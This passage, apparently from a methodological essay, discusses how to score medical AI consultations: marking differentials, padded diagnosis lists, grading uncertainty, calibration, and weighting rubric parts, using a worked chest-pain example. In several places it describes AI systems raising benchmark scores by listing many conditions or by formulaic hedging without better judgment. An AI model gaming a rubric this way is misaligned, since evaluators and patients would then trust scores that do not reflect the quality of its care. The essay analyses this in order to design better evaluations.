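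Much of that contrast comes from the marking. A differential has several correct entries, and the whole answer fails if it omits one or includes an extra one. The medical website Peter Attia MD reports accuracy of around 75% on the differential when partly correct answers earn credit. The two figures are compatible, because a model that judges each of six options correctly 75% of the time, independently, gets all six right only 18% of the time, a failure rate of 82%.

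However, the gap remains even with partial credit. In a regression on accuracy, the final diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points higher than the differential. Some of this must reflect the task, since the final diagnosis comes after the test results and the differential before them. Even so, a high score on the final diagnosis is a poor guide to the quality of the differential.

Rao and colleagues finished their analysis in December 2025, and developers have since replaced the models they tested. Newer releases did better within the study, with GPT-5 outscoring GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Pro outscoring Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have understated what some models could do. Zhu and colleagues tested later models, and Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max were among the leaders on clinical decisions. The best system in their main comparison passed only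 23.4% of consultations overall, but a pass also required good communication and correct use of software tools, so we can't tell from that figure whether the gap between differential and final diagnosis has narrowed.

### The objection to long lists

A system can raise its Bond score or its top-10 accuracy by listing more conditions. If the list has no limit, a system that names every known cause of upper-abdominal discomfort is certain to include the right one and loses no points for the wrong ones.

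In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd criticizes the study by Brodeur and colleagues, whose instructions to the model set no limit on the length of the differential. Citing the study's supplement, allenlimd reports that o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 66.3% of 101 cases and among its first ten in 81.2%. allenlimd argues that the 15-point gap reflects the value of listing many conditions, not precision in diagnosis.

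The gap amounts to 15 cases in which the correct diagnosis ranked between second and tenth. That alone does not show padding, because even a good ranked list will sometimes have the right answer in second place, and a differential is partly meant for such cases. The top-2 and top-3 figures would help show whether the list was padded. If most of the 15 were second or third, the model was ranking well, but if most were eighth or ninth, it was probably benefiting from the length of its list.

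The AMIE study had a similar imbalance. AMIE gave ten diagnoses for each patient, while the physicians gave between three and ten, averaging 5.39. AMIE therefore had almost twice as many chances to be right at top-10. But it also beat the physicians at top-1, where a longer list doesn't help, so list length can't fully explain its advantage.

The objection is more persuasive for the parts of Brodeur and colleagues' study that scored tests and treatment. In one example, a rubric for investigating weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for unnecessary tests. An abdominal scan earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food. On the management cases scored with this kind of rubric, o1-preview scored 89% and physicians 34%. In a separate exercise, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned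 out to have Crohn's disease. The plan was still rated "helpful", which earned it 1 point out of 2.

According to allenlimd, the model's advantage was largest where the rubric rewarded long answers. It was not statistically significant for diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, or for a set of unpublished diagnostic cases. This pattern fits the objection but doesn't prove it. The experiments used different cases and different groups of physicians, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Cutting the model's lists to the length of the physicians' lists and grading them again would test the objection directly.

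### Making a list earn its score

The easiest remedy is to limit the length of the list. Lim and colleagues had every model give five diagnoses, and the AMIE study set a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. A maximum makes the comparison between people and machines fairer, though any single number will suit some patients better than others, since tiredness has far more plausible causes than a swollen ankle after a fall. A minimum is harder to defend, because it would have forced Consultation B to add two diagnoses whether or not they helped.

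Credit can also fall with rank. A common scheme gives 1 for the correct diagnosis in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/3 in third, so a system gains little from adding a guess at the bottom. This works for the leading diagnosis but not for every entry. A torn aorta, for example, often belongs low on the list, and a system should not lose marks for putting it there.

Penalties for unsupported diagnoses discourage padding more directly. H-DDx applies a mild penalty by lowering the score for each unrelated entry. Zhu and colleagues withhold the top tier from a response that lists too many diagnoses, but both "accurate" and "acceptable" count as a pass, so their published pass rates don't reflect the penalty. If evaluators define "unsupported" as "improbable", systems will learn to leave out rare emergencies. A safer definition is a condition that nothing in the patient's history suggests and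 that the key does not list.

The last remedy is to require the must-not-miss diagnosis. A list that omits the dangerous condition loses marks, however many others it includes. This requirement doesn't test whether the AI acts on the danger. In Consultation A, the AI named the heart attack but still told the man to take an antacid, so naming a danger and acting on it need separate scores.

The rubric for the man with diabetes combines these remedies and counts only the first five entries:

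- The leading diagnosis earns 2 points if heart attack or acute coronary syndrome comes first, 1 if it comes second or third, and 0 otherwise.
- The differential earns 2 points for including the must-not-miss diagnosis and 1 for each acceptable alternative, up to two. It loses 1 for each unsupported entry but can't fall below 0.

Consultation A gets 1 out of 2 for its leading diagnosis and 3 out of 4 for its differential, because the grader accepts "indigestion" as an everyday name for acid reflux. Consultation B gets 2 out of 2 for its leading diagnosis and 2 out of 4 for its differential. A list of ten diagnoses with heart attack ninth would get a perfect Bond score, but under this rubric it would get 0 for the leading diagnosis and at most 2 for the differential.

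If the evaluator added the two parts, both consultations would score 4 points out of 6. That is reasonable for the lists alone, because A offered the better range of diagnoses and B the better first choice. Consultation A is dangerous mainly because of its advice, which the key covers under the required action and the critical errors.

### Judging the list by what was known

How broad a differential should be depends on the decision point. While the man is at home, it should list heart attack first, followed by several alternatives. Once blood tests and a heart tracing have confirmed the heart attack, the same list would be too broad.

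Brodeur and colleagues tested how diagnostic accuracy changes with the available information. They gave o1, the successor to o1-preview, and two attending physicians the records of 76 emergency patients at three stages of care. At triage, with little more than the complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note, o1 was right in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 55.3% and 50.0%. By admission, o1 was right in 81.6% and the physicians in 78.9% and 69.7%. Accounts of the study differ on what "right" means. The post by allenlimd says the correct diagnosis was at the top of the list, while epocrates, a medical reference service, says "correct or near-correct".

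The patients' diseases were the same at all three stages, so the later improvement came from better information. Some of the triage answers that graders marked wrong may have been the best anyone could have given at the time, so 67.1% does not measure how often the model reasoned well. The comparison between the model and the physicians is still fair, because they all had the same records.

Marking against the eventual diagnosis can also reward luck. If the man with diabetes had turned out to have a rare adrenal tumour, a system that named the tumour first because of some sweating would get full marks, and one that suspected a heart attack would get none. An answer key fixed at the decision point prevents this. Some studies use the treating doctor's diagnosis as the reference, so any mistakes that doctor made become part of the answer key.

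The evidence available also depends on what the system asked. To separate gathering evidence from interpreting it, the AMIE researchers had AMIE produce differentials from the physicians' conversations as well as its own. A model grader found these differentials about equally accurate in both cases, and more accurate than the physicians' own. This suggests that AMIE was better than the physicians at interpreting information but no better at gathering it.

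## Scoring how uncertainty is handled

Nobody can be certain that the man with diabetes is having a heart attack while he is at home, without an ECG or blood tests. A good system tells him how likely a heart attack is, revises that estimate when he mentions a new symptom, and asks about symptoms he hasn't mentioned. Rubrics often merge these skills into a single item such as "handles uncertainty well", even though a system can be good at one and bad at another. For example, it can ask every useful question and then overstate its conclusion.

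Jiang and colleagues score the three skills separately on their five-level scale. In paraphrase, the low, middle and high anchors are:

| Skill | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence | Sounds certain about an ambiguous case and admits no limits | Says that there is doubt and where it comes from, such as a missing X-ray | Separates what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, explains the main doubts, and suggests a sensible way to reduce them where that is relevant |
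| Revising a belief | Ignores important new evidence or moves in the wrong direction | Moves in the right direction but misjudges the strength of the evidence or how likely the disease was beforehand | Weighs both, and changes the ranking and the stated confidence by a fitting amount |
| Asking for information | Does not ask about an immediate serious risk, or makes no real attempt to fill a critical gap | Asks for everything essential, but in a poor order or with little focus | Asks for everything essential, chooses questions that separate the possibilities, and makes clear why the answers matter |

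In consultation B, the system told the man that this could be a heart attack. "Could be" is about right before any tests, and level 4 requires confidence in proportion to the evidence. But the system never said that it lacked a heart tracing and blood tests, and even level 3 requires it to state the source of its doubt. Under the key's rule for close calls, B gets the lower score, 3. In consultation A, the system listed a heart attack as its second possibility but didn't explain why it couldn't rule one out. Its only caution was advice to see a doctor next week, which scores 2.

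Revision is harder to score because the grader has to see the system's assessment before and after the new fact. Both systems gave their diagnoses only at the end, so Jiang and colleagues would mark the item as not applicable. An evaluator could require the system to give its leading diagnosis before the man mentions the sweating and again afterwards. But this interrupts the consultation, and a system that has just named indigestion may be slower to change its diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues also warn against counting related findings twice. Sweating and clammy skin, for example, are nearly the same sign, and a system that treats them as independent will become too confident.

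### When a system misses an essential question

Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, a system that fails to ask for an essential fact in time can score at most 2 out of 5 for information seeking, however relevant its other questions are. The score drops to 1 if the missing fact concerns an immediate serious danger. The rule doesn't apply if the system meets the requirement in another clinically acceptable way, which the rater must document. For example, a system with access to the man's medical record could learn about his diabetes without asking.

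Suppose a third system asks the man every question in the key except the one about other symptoms. A simple count would give it seven out of eight, or 88%. Under the essential-question rule it scores 1, because the missing question would have revealed his sweating, which bears directly on whether he needs an ambulance. Consultation B included only the three essential questions and scores 4. Consultation A included all eight but scores 3, because five of them were less urgent and the man needed an ambulance.

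The rule makes the choice of essential questions very important. If whoever writes the key wrongly marks the question about smoking as essential, an excellent consultation can score no higher than 2. Jiang and colleagues present the limit as a proposal, not an evidence-based threshold, and nobody has yet tested their rubric for reliability. They note that even trained examiners using an adapted version of ART reached only fair-to-good agreement on reasoning scores. They recommend a pilot on 10 to 20 cases before any large study.

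The rubric for the man with diabetes already marks each question yes or no, so scoring information seeking again would penalise a missed question twice. Its five-level uncertainty scale therefore covers only stated confidence, on which Consultation A scores 2 and Consultation B scores 3. Uncertainty as a whole makes up 10% to 15% of the total in Jiang and colleagues' sample weightings.

### Why "see a doctor" earns little

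Jiang and colleagues give a score of 2 to a response that hedges with advice like "Please consult a doctor" without addressing the particular doubt. Such advice fits almost any patient, and it leaves the patient not knowing whether to go tonight or next week, or what the doctor needs to rule out.

*IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations about skin problems in which the patient sends a photograph. Eight models each handled the same 155 scenarios, and two language models graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on safety, accuracy and uncertainty. The uncertainty scale measures how well the system's stated confidence matches what anyone could know from a chat and a photograph. Saying "I'm not a doctor" adds little to the score. A system scores better when it ties its uncertainty to an observation, such as that the photo is too blurred to show whether a mole's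 edge is irregular.

A referral can still score highly on safety, where Xenochristou and colleagues look mainly for a firm, unconditional referral when the condition requires one. Graders should score "See a dermatologist this week" as an action. Conditional referrals did worse. Safety scores averaged 3.24 for malignant conditions and 3.51 for benign ones, and the team attributes the gap to reassuring explanations followed by advice to seek care only if the problem had not improved in a week or two. Such advice gives a patient with skin cancer a reason to wait, even though it sounds suitably modest.

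Two clinicians rated 35 of the conversations for safety and accuracy, and Xenochristou and colleagues used the ratings to refine the model graders' instructions. The share of conversations in which the graders' safety scores came within one point of the clinicians' rose from 74.3% to 88.6%, matching the rate at which the clinicians agreed with each other. No clinician rated the handling of uncertainty. The team considered this a judgment about epistemic "style", not a direct clinical decision, and reported the graders' uncertainty scores as a complementary signal.

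We don't know whether a doctor would give similar uncertainty scores. The two model graders came within one point of each other 99.2% of the time, but this is weak evidence that a doctor would agree with them. Most scores were close to the average of 3.30, so large disagreements were unlikely, and two models can share a bias toward a certain kind of sentence. The graders, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight models under test, and they scored highest on uncertainty, at 3.60 and 3.57. They may have deserved those scores, but it is hard to tell without clinicians' ratings.

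*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader can affect scores. Afrasyab took 50 HealthBench conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and had four models reply. Replies earned credit for recognising the gap, qualifying the answer or asking a question. In a sample of 50 replies, four model graders each credited between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians credited 52% and 70%.

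The model graders were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the two clinicians also differed by 18 percentage points, so the correct rate is uncertain. Afrasyab also judged that, of the 33 distinct prompts behind the sample, 14 were still answerable after the automatic deletion and 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which expressing doubt was not the right test. When he kept only clinical questions that had lost important information, the gap between the model graders and the human consensus grew from 21 to 29 percentage points. He was one of the three raters behind that consensus and also decided which questions to keep, so the larger gap needs independent confirmation.

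### Calibration needs many cases

A rater can judge from one case whether "could be a heart attack" suits the evidence, but not whether the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated system should be wrong about 30% of the time when it states 70% confidence, so one wrong diagnosis does not show that it is poorly calibrated. An evaluator has to collect many diagnoses with a stated confidence of about 70% and check whether about 70% of them are correct.

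The Brier score is a common way to summarise how closely stated confidence matches whether the diagnosis was right. For each case, the evaluator takes the stated confidence, subtracts 1 if the diagnosis was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average over all cases, and lower is better.

Suppose two systems are each right 70% of the time. One always states 95% confidence and the other always states 70%:

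- 95% confidence: 0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.00175 + 0.27075 = 0.2725
- 70% confidence: 0.7 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

An accuracy score would rank the two systems equally. The first system overstated its confidence by 25 points, and the square of that is the 0.0625 difference between their scores. Nearly all of the first system's score comes from the cases where it was confident and wrong.

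The second system is calibrated but not very helpful, since it gives every patient the same probability. Another system might give a probability of 90% for 60 patients and be right about 54 of them, and give 40% for another 40 and be right about 16. It is also calibrated and right 70% of the time overall, but its Brier score is 0.15. A doctor using it would know which diagnoses to double-check.

Checking calibration takes many cases. If a system is right in 70% of 20 cases, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, too wide to reliably distinguish good calibration from considerable overconfidence. With 100 cases, the margin is about 9 points. These figures also assume that the system states its confidence as a number, but patients usually read words such as "probably". An evaluator can ask for a percentage after the consultation, but this tests a number that the patient never saw.

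A calibrated system can also give terrible advice. Suppose the system in Consultation A had correctly estimated a 30% chance of a heart attack for patients like this one. Indigestion could still be more likely, but a 30% chance of a heart attack is more than enough reason to call an ambulance. The Brier score would not penalize the system for failing to advise this, because it measures only the probability.

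### How language models revise a diagnosis

The script concordance test measures revision more directly than a free conversation can, because each question asks how far one new fact should shift a diagnosis. For the man with diabetes, the sweating should make a heart attack more likely. Learning that he had his appendix out as a child should not change the likelihood, so the correct response is 0.

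In a 2025 NEJM AI study, McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 questions of this kind and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

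Models chose large shifts too often and failed to identify facts that should not have affected the diagnosis. The Gateway, a University of Alberta newspaper, reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. Models tuned for reasoning were especially likely to choose large shifts. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, behind GPT-4o's 63.6%, although o1-preview usually did better on other medical benchmarks.

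Some of this may come from the format's known bias against extreme answers, which means a model loses marks for its habits as well as its judgment. But the format doesn't explain why a model would rate an irrelevant fact as significant, since it could have answered 0. That mistake could matter in a consultation. The man's heavy dinner is weak evidence about his heart, and a system that gives it too much weight will reach the same conclusion as Consultation A.

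Developers have since replaced the models in that study. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on a suite of 30 benchmarks that includes the public script concordance questions. Its main rankings combine results from many benchmarks, so a high rank doesn't show that a model has stopped overreacting to new facts.

*ER-Reason* (2025, revised May 2026) adapts the format to emergency patients and uses three emergency physicians as the reference panel. The panel is small because the work requires specialists and takes a lot of their time. But under the usual scoring formula, a three-member panel can give only credits of 0, ½ and 1. If each member picks a different answer, three of the five possible answers earn full marks. This is a good reason to use the larger panels that Fournier and colleagues advise.

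### Doubt that disappears in rewriting

A system may handle uncertainty well while talking to the patient but fail to preserve it in the summary. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested this with 1,200 hospital documents in which they had marked 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Three models summarised the documents for another clinician and rewrote them in plain language for patients. Du and colleagues checked whether each condition that remained in the new text was stated with the same degree of certainty.

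With ordinary instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned roughly two in five of the surviving phrases into definite statements, for example changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". They rarely made a phrase more doubtful. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but the best result was only about 63%. The plain-language versions were worse than the clinical summaries, which is unfortunate because patients are less able to check the evidence.

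The models could often recognise the distinctions they failed to keep. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the right level to 78.4% of a sample of phrases. A standard measure of text similarity did not detect the problem, giving the rewritten documents scores of around 82%.

These figures should be read with some caution. Du and colleagues extracted the phrases with a rule-based program, and reviewers found 82% of a sample correct. More than a third of the phrases were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", so the overall rate measures whether models keep negatives as well as whether they keep doubt. All three models were small or inexpensive, and none was conducting a consultation. Still, many consultations end with a written summary, which a grader can easily compare with the conversation. If a system told the man that it could not rule out a heart attack and then wrote "indigestion"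 in the note for his doctor, the note should lose marks.

### Judging the consultation too late

Many tests begin after someone has turned a patient's vague complaint into a clear medical problem. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, call the distance between the complaint and the clear problem the "preformulation gap". They argue that good results on well-prepared cases do not support claims about a patient's first contact with a system, because harm may happen before the system has the facts.

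In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, language models working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. The models had the medical knowledge, but it did not reliably reach the people using them.

For their experiment, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with short, misspelled messages. One patient is a 60-year-old man who says his stomach hurts and later that he is going to "drink and sleep". They ran three models on each case twice, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to ask about urgent matters before giving advice. Without the instruction, the first reply included home-care advice in 9 of 12 runs. One model suggested ginger tea and a heating pad for the man's stomach. Another took "drink" to mean water and told him small sips were a good idea.

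With the instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice. But the systems did not necessarily ask better questions. In another set of runs, a simulated patient with vomiting revealed facts only when asked. The decisive fact was that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. Diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Once the patient disclosed the missed insulin, every model recognised the danger.

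A test would therefore have missed the problem if it had disclosed the diabetes at the outset, or in the third message of a fixed script regardless of what the system asked. Under the essential-question rule, a system that never asked about diabetes would score at most 2 for information seeking, even if its final advice was cautious.

The experiment is too small to show how often this happens in practice. The team wrote the cases itself, scored the transcripts without blinding, and had no doctors for comparison. None of the cases involved a harmless complaint for which immediate home-care advice would have been fine. Hua and colleagues accept that early advice is sometimes reasonable and treat it as a sign of poor sequence, not as an error in itself. They also criticise earlier interactive tests for starting from scenarios that researchers designed, but their own cases do the same. Their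 recommendation to start from the patient's own words is still sound and easy to follow. The case of the man with diabetes follows it by opening with his dinner and his discomfort.

### Does the score reward a style of speech?

One might object that an uncertainty score mostly rewards cautious wording. A developer could raise a model's score without improving its judgment by training it to say that a photograph has limits and that several explanations are possible.

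IMCBench gives this objection some support. GPT-5.2 ranked first on uncertainty but second-to-last on safety, where 29% of its conversations scored 2 or less. Every model also had instructions not to give a definitive diagnosis and to acknowledge the limits of a remote consultation, so the uncertainty score may partly measure how well a model followed those instructions.

One reply is that wording affects what people do. The man might go to bed if told "This is indigestion", but go to hospital if told "I can't rule out a heart attack". Du and colleagues make the same point about hospital notes, where "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan and "pneumonia" to immediate treatment. They have not yet measured how often altered wording changes a real decision. Even if wording matters, a grader still has to judge whether an expressed doubt is justified or merely rehearsed.

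Changing the evidence is a better test. A system with a fixed habit of hedging will sound equally unsure whether the evidence is weak or strong. Xenochristou and colleagues came close to this test with 800 conversations in which they varied the quality of the photograph and how clearly the patient described the problem:

| Patient's description | Photograph | Accuracy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
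| Clear | Good | 3.29 | 3.49 |
| Clear | Degraded | 2.63 | 3.80 |
| Poor | Good | 2.58 | 3.81 |
| Poor | Degraded | 2.58 | 3.80 |

The models apparently hedged more when the information got worse, rather than always hedging the same amount. But the uncertainty score was almost the same whether one source of information was poor or both were. This looks more like switching to a cautious mode than weighing the evidence, and the team calls the response appropriate but "potentially formulaic".

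It would also be useful to test the reverse, by running the man's case again after a heart tracing and blood tests have confirmed the heart attack. "This could be a heart attack" would then be too weak, and a system that used the same words in both versions should lose marks in the second. Evaluators can also check calibration across many cases, where cautious phrases do not help a system whose stated probabilities are wrong. A system could still do fairly well on calibration by always stating its average accuracy, as the one that always said 70% did, so evaluators should check that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

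Within a single case, the best protection is to require a specific doubt that the grader can check against the key. For the man with diabetes, "I can't be certain" would earn few points. Consultation B would have scored at least 4 if it had said "I can't rule out a heart attack without a heart tracing and blood tests, so you need to go now", because that specifies the missing evidence and how to get it.

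## Weighting the parts and adding them up

Additive scoring gives a consultation a single score by summing points or averaging the marks for its parts. Most medical AI benchmarks use it in some form. Strength in one part can offset weakness in another, and the extent depends on the weights (how much each part counts toward the total).

### Points for good and bad behaviour

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, is the usual template. According to *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench*, its 262 physicians came from 60 countries. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its design alongside their own in *ClinConsensus*. Physicians wrote a median of 11 criteria per conversation and assigned positive points to desirable behaviour and negative points to undesirable behaviour. GPT-4.1 grades the responses. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency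 referrals, context seeking and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to an axis, such as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

The score for one conversation is:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total positive points available

Five criteria for the 58-year-old man might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
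|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care now | +10 |
| Asks about other symptoms | +6 |
| Mentions a possible heart attack | +5 |
| Gives its advice in plain words | +4 |
| Advises an antacid and waiting | −9 |

Consultation A earns 6 + 5 + 4 − 9 = 6 points out of 25, or 24%. Consultation B earns all 25. The large weights on the emergency items rank the two correctly here, but they work only while the list is short. If the author adds ten 5-point items for useful questions and explanations, and only Consultation A meets them, Consultation A scores 56 out of 75, or 75%, and Consultation B scores 33%.

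Penalties can push a score below zero, so evaluators clip it to a range from 0 to 1. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 2,756 cases from online medical communities and clips the score for each case. On HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark from OpenAI, evaluators clip only the final average. Clipping each case keeps any harm that would take the score below zero from lowering the average. If a system scores −20% on one case, for plainly worded but dangerous advice, and 80% on another, its average is 40% when each case is clipped and 30% when only the average is clipped.

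Yan and colleagues also had a small language model set the weights, from −10 to 10, with the extremes meant for life-critical details. Two physicians reviewed the criteria from 50 cases for accuracy and relevance, but their review does not establish whether a criterion weighted 10 should have been weighted 6.

### HealthBench scores, old and new

A HealthBench score depends heavily on which version of the benchmark produced it. A chart from OpenAI gives results for three:

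| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

Hard contains the more challenging conversations, and Consensus uses criteria that at least two physicians validated. GPT-4o scores nearly as well as GPT-5 on Consensus but gets 0.0 on Hard. That 0.0 may be a negative average clipped to zero, in which case the chart doesn't show how bad the replies were.

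These models are now old, and the original HealthBench no longer separates newer ones well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that combines medical benchmarks into an index, ran eight models on it and left it out of the index for that reason. The project kept HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases. In each case, a clinician is talking to a model, and the model under test writes the next reply. The scoring adjusts for length to limit the advantage of long answers. *InclusionMed* ran each model on every case eight times, which gave 4,200 grades per model.

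The benchmark covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. It came out alongside a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. The model's lead was smallest in consultations, where it scored 51.0 and the physicians scored 42.7. In writing and documentation, the model scored 64.1 and the physicians scored 32.1, so these tasks account for a good deal of its overall lead.

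The *InclusionMed* results from November 2026 show a similar unevenness in newer models. The top ten models in its index all did better on HealthBench Professional's patient communication tasks than on its clinical decision tasks.

The index is also a weighted total, averaging five benchmarks at 20% each. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 49.1, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 48.9. Three of the five benchmarks test work with software tools, such as processing insurance requests, so tool use makes up 60% of the index. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth of 22 models on the reasoning benchmarks but twentieth on the tool-use ones, so anyone choosing a system to talk to patients would want to know which rank is relevant to that job.

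### Where published weights come from

Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) grade whole consultations in *AIPatient Arena*. They built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 people, gave each model up to 15 turns to question the patient, and then required a diagnosis and a list of drugs. GPT-5 graded the results on eight dimensions. Each score starts at 5 and loses marks for specified failures, up to a limit for each kind of failure. The total is a weighted average of the eight scores.

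Jiang and colleagues offer three sets of weights for their seven domains, to suit different tasks. The categories in the two schemes don't match exactly, but a rough comparison is possible:

| Part | AIPatient Arena | Jiang: diagnosis | Jiang: long-term records | Jiang: communication and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 25% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Uncertainty | 10% (unclear answers from the patient) | 10% | 10% | 15% |
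| Safety | 20% (medication only) | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Communication | 15% (explanations and conduct) | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Everything else | 30% | 45% | 60% | 30% |

Niu and colleagues gave diagnosis and medication the most weight because these directly affect clinical decisions and patient safety. They gave professional conduct only 5% because they consider it a minimum standard that does little to separate good decisions from bad ones. They fixed the weights before testing. Jiang and colleagues base their weights on the task. The order of events counts for a quarter of the total when a system reads years of records, and for nothing in a single diagnostic case. They call these weight profiles "proposed design options" and say they have not validated them.

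These are sensible reasons, but neither team derived a weight from data on harm. That would require measuring how often each kind of failure injures patients and how badly, which is much harder than grading transcripts. Until someone does it, a 20% weight for safety is an opinion about importance, and two informed people could reasonably choose 10% and 30%.

The choice of weights has some effect on the rankings. In Niu and colleagues' main results, GPT-5.5 came first with 3.76 out of 5, GPT-5 second with 3.69 and Qwen3.5 third with 3.64. With equal weights for all eight dimensions, GPT-5.5 stays first, but Qwen3.5 passes GPT-5, 3.84 to 3.83, and Claude 4.0 Sonnet rises from joint seventh to fifth. These changes are small, but a ranking reported without scores would not show how narrow the gap between second and third place is.

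How much a mistake lowers the total depends on both the marks deducted and the weight of the dimension. Recommending a drug that could harm the patient loses 0.5 marks in medication safety, which has a weight of 20%, so the total falls by 0.1. Repeating a question loses 0.5 marks in interviewing, which has a weight of 10%, so two repeated questions lower the total as much as one dangerous drug. MedGemma recommended at least one unsafe drug in 39% of cases and GPT-5 in 9%, yet their totals were 3.41 and 3.69.

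### The dangerous consultation wins

Suppose a second evaluator ignores the detailed point rules for the man with diabetes and scores five parts of each consultation out of 100 by general impression. The evaluator likes Consultation A's broad list, full history and modest tone, and gives its plan 40 because it at least included a follow-up visit.

| Part | Weight | Consultation A | Consultation B |
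|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 30% | 80 | 70 |
| History | 20% | 95 | 60 |
| Uncertainty | 20% | 85 | 65 |
| Management | 20% | 40 | 90 |
| Communication | 10% | 95 | 60 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **77.5** | **70** |

Consultation A scores 7.5 points higher overall, despite its dangerous advice. Management accounts for a fifth of the total, so A loses 10 points for its 50-point deficit there, and it gains 17.5 on the other parts.

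Now let the weight on management rise while the other four shrink in proportion. Without management, A averages 86.9 and B averages 65. If *w* is the weight on management, the two totals are:

- Consultation A: 86.9 × (1 − *w*) + 40 × *w*
- Consultation B: 65 × (1 − *w*) + 90 × *w*

The two systems score the same when *w* is about 0.304. A scores higher below that weight, and B scores higher above it. Weights of 25% and 35% would both sound reasonable, but they would lead evaluators to recommend different systems. All four published weightings give their safety part less than 30%.

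A heavier weight corrects the order but still leaves the dangerous consultation's score too high. With management at 50%, B leads by 77.5 to 63.4, but a score of 63.4 still suggests a mediocre consultation rather than one that could kill the patient.

The ranking depends on the marks as well as the weights. Under the stricter rubric, both consultations earned 4 out of 6 for diagnosis, while for stated confidence A earned 2 out of 5 and B earned 3. If these marks, as percentages, replace the second evaluator's impressions for diagnosis and uncertainty, the totals become 64.5 for A and 68 for B. Better anchors can therefore correct a ranking that the weights would have got wrong, but evaluators shouldn't rely on this. They can at least publish the weight at which the order changes. If that is 30% and the chosen weight is 20%, readers can see that the ranking depends on the choice of weight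 and ask the evaluator to justify it.

### Items that do not apply

When a domain does not apply to a case, Jiang and colleagues remove its weight and scale up the rest so that they again add up to 100%. For example, if a test asked only for a history and a list of diagnoses, management would drop out, and the remaining weights of 30, 20, 20 and 10 would become 37.5, 25, 25 and 12.5.

Leaving management out of the score is fair when the task really excludes it, but it creates a loophole if graders can mark something "not applicable" because the system failed to do it. Removing management raises Consultation A from 77.5 to 86.9 and lowers Consultation B from 70 to 65. A system that gave the man no plan would benefit in the same way as A if graders marked management "not applicable". Jiang and colleagues therefore want case authors to decide which items apply before anyone reads a response,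 and a missing answer to an applicable item counts as poor performance.

If part of a transcript is lost and the grader cannot tell whether the system advised calling an ambulance, that item is "indeterminate", but it still applies. The evaluator reports the other marks and the reason for the gap, and gives no total. Scaling up the remaining weights would mean assuming that the system did as well on this item as on the others.

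Totals are also not comparable between cases scored on different items. A score of 80 on a case with a management decision does not mean the same as a score of 80 on one without it.

### Counting one error twice

Consultation A's main fault was treating a likely heart attack as a stomach problem. A grader could deduct marks for this three times, under diagnosis, uncertainty and management. If the second evaluator took another 20 marks off both diagnosis and uncertainty for the slow advice, A's total would fall to 67.5 and B would win.

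That is a better result, but the method is poor. Repeated deductions give an error extra weight that readers can't see in the published weights. The amount depends on how many headings the error happens to fit, and another grader might deduct for it only once.

Jiang and colleagues address this by giving each error an identifier and a main heading. An error can lower the mark under a second heading only if it had a separate consequence there, and the grader has to link the two. For example, failing to ask about sweating belongs under information seeking. It would also lower the mark for the problem summary if the system then wrote "no other symptoms", because that adds a false statement to the omission.

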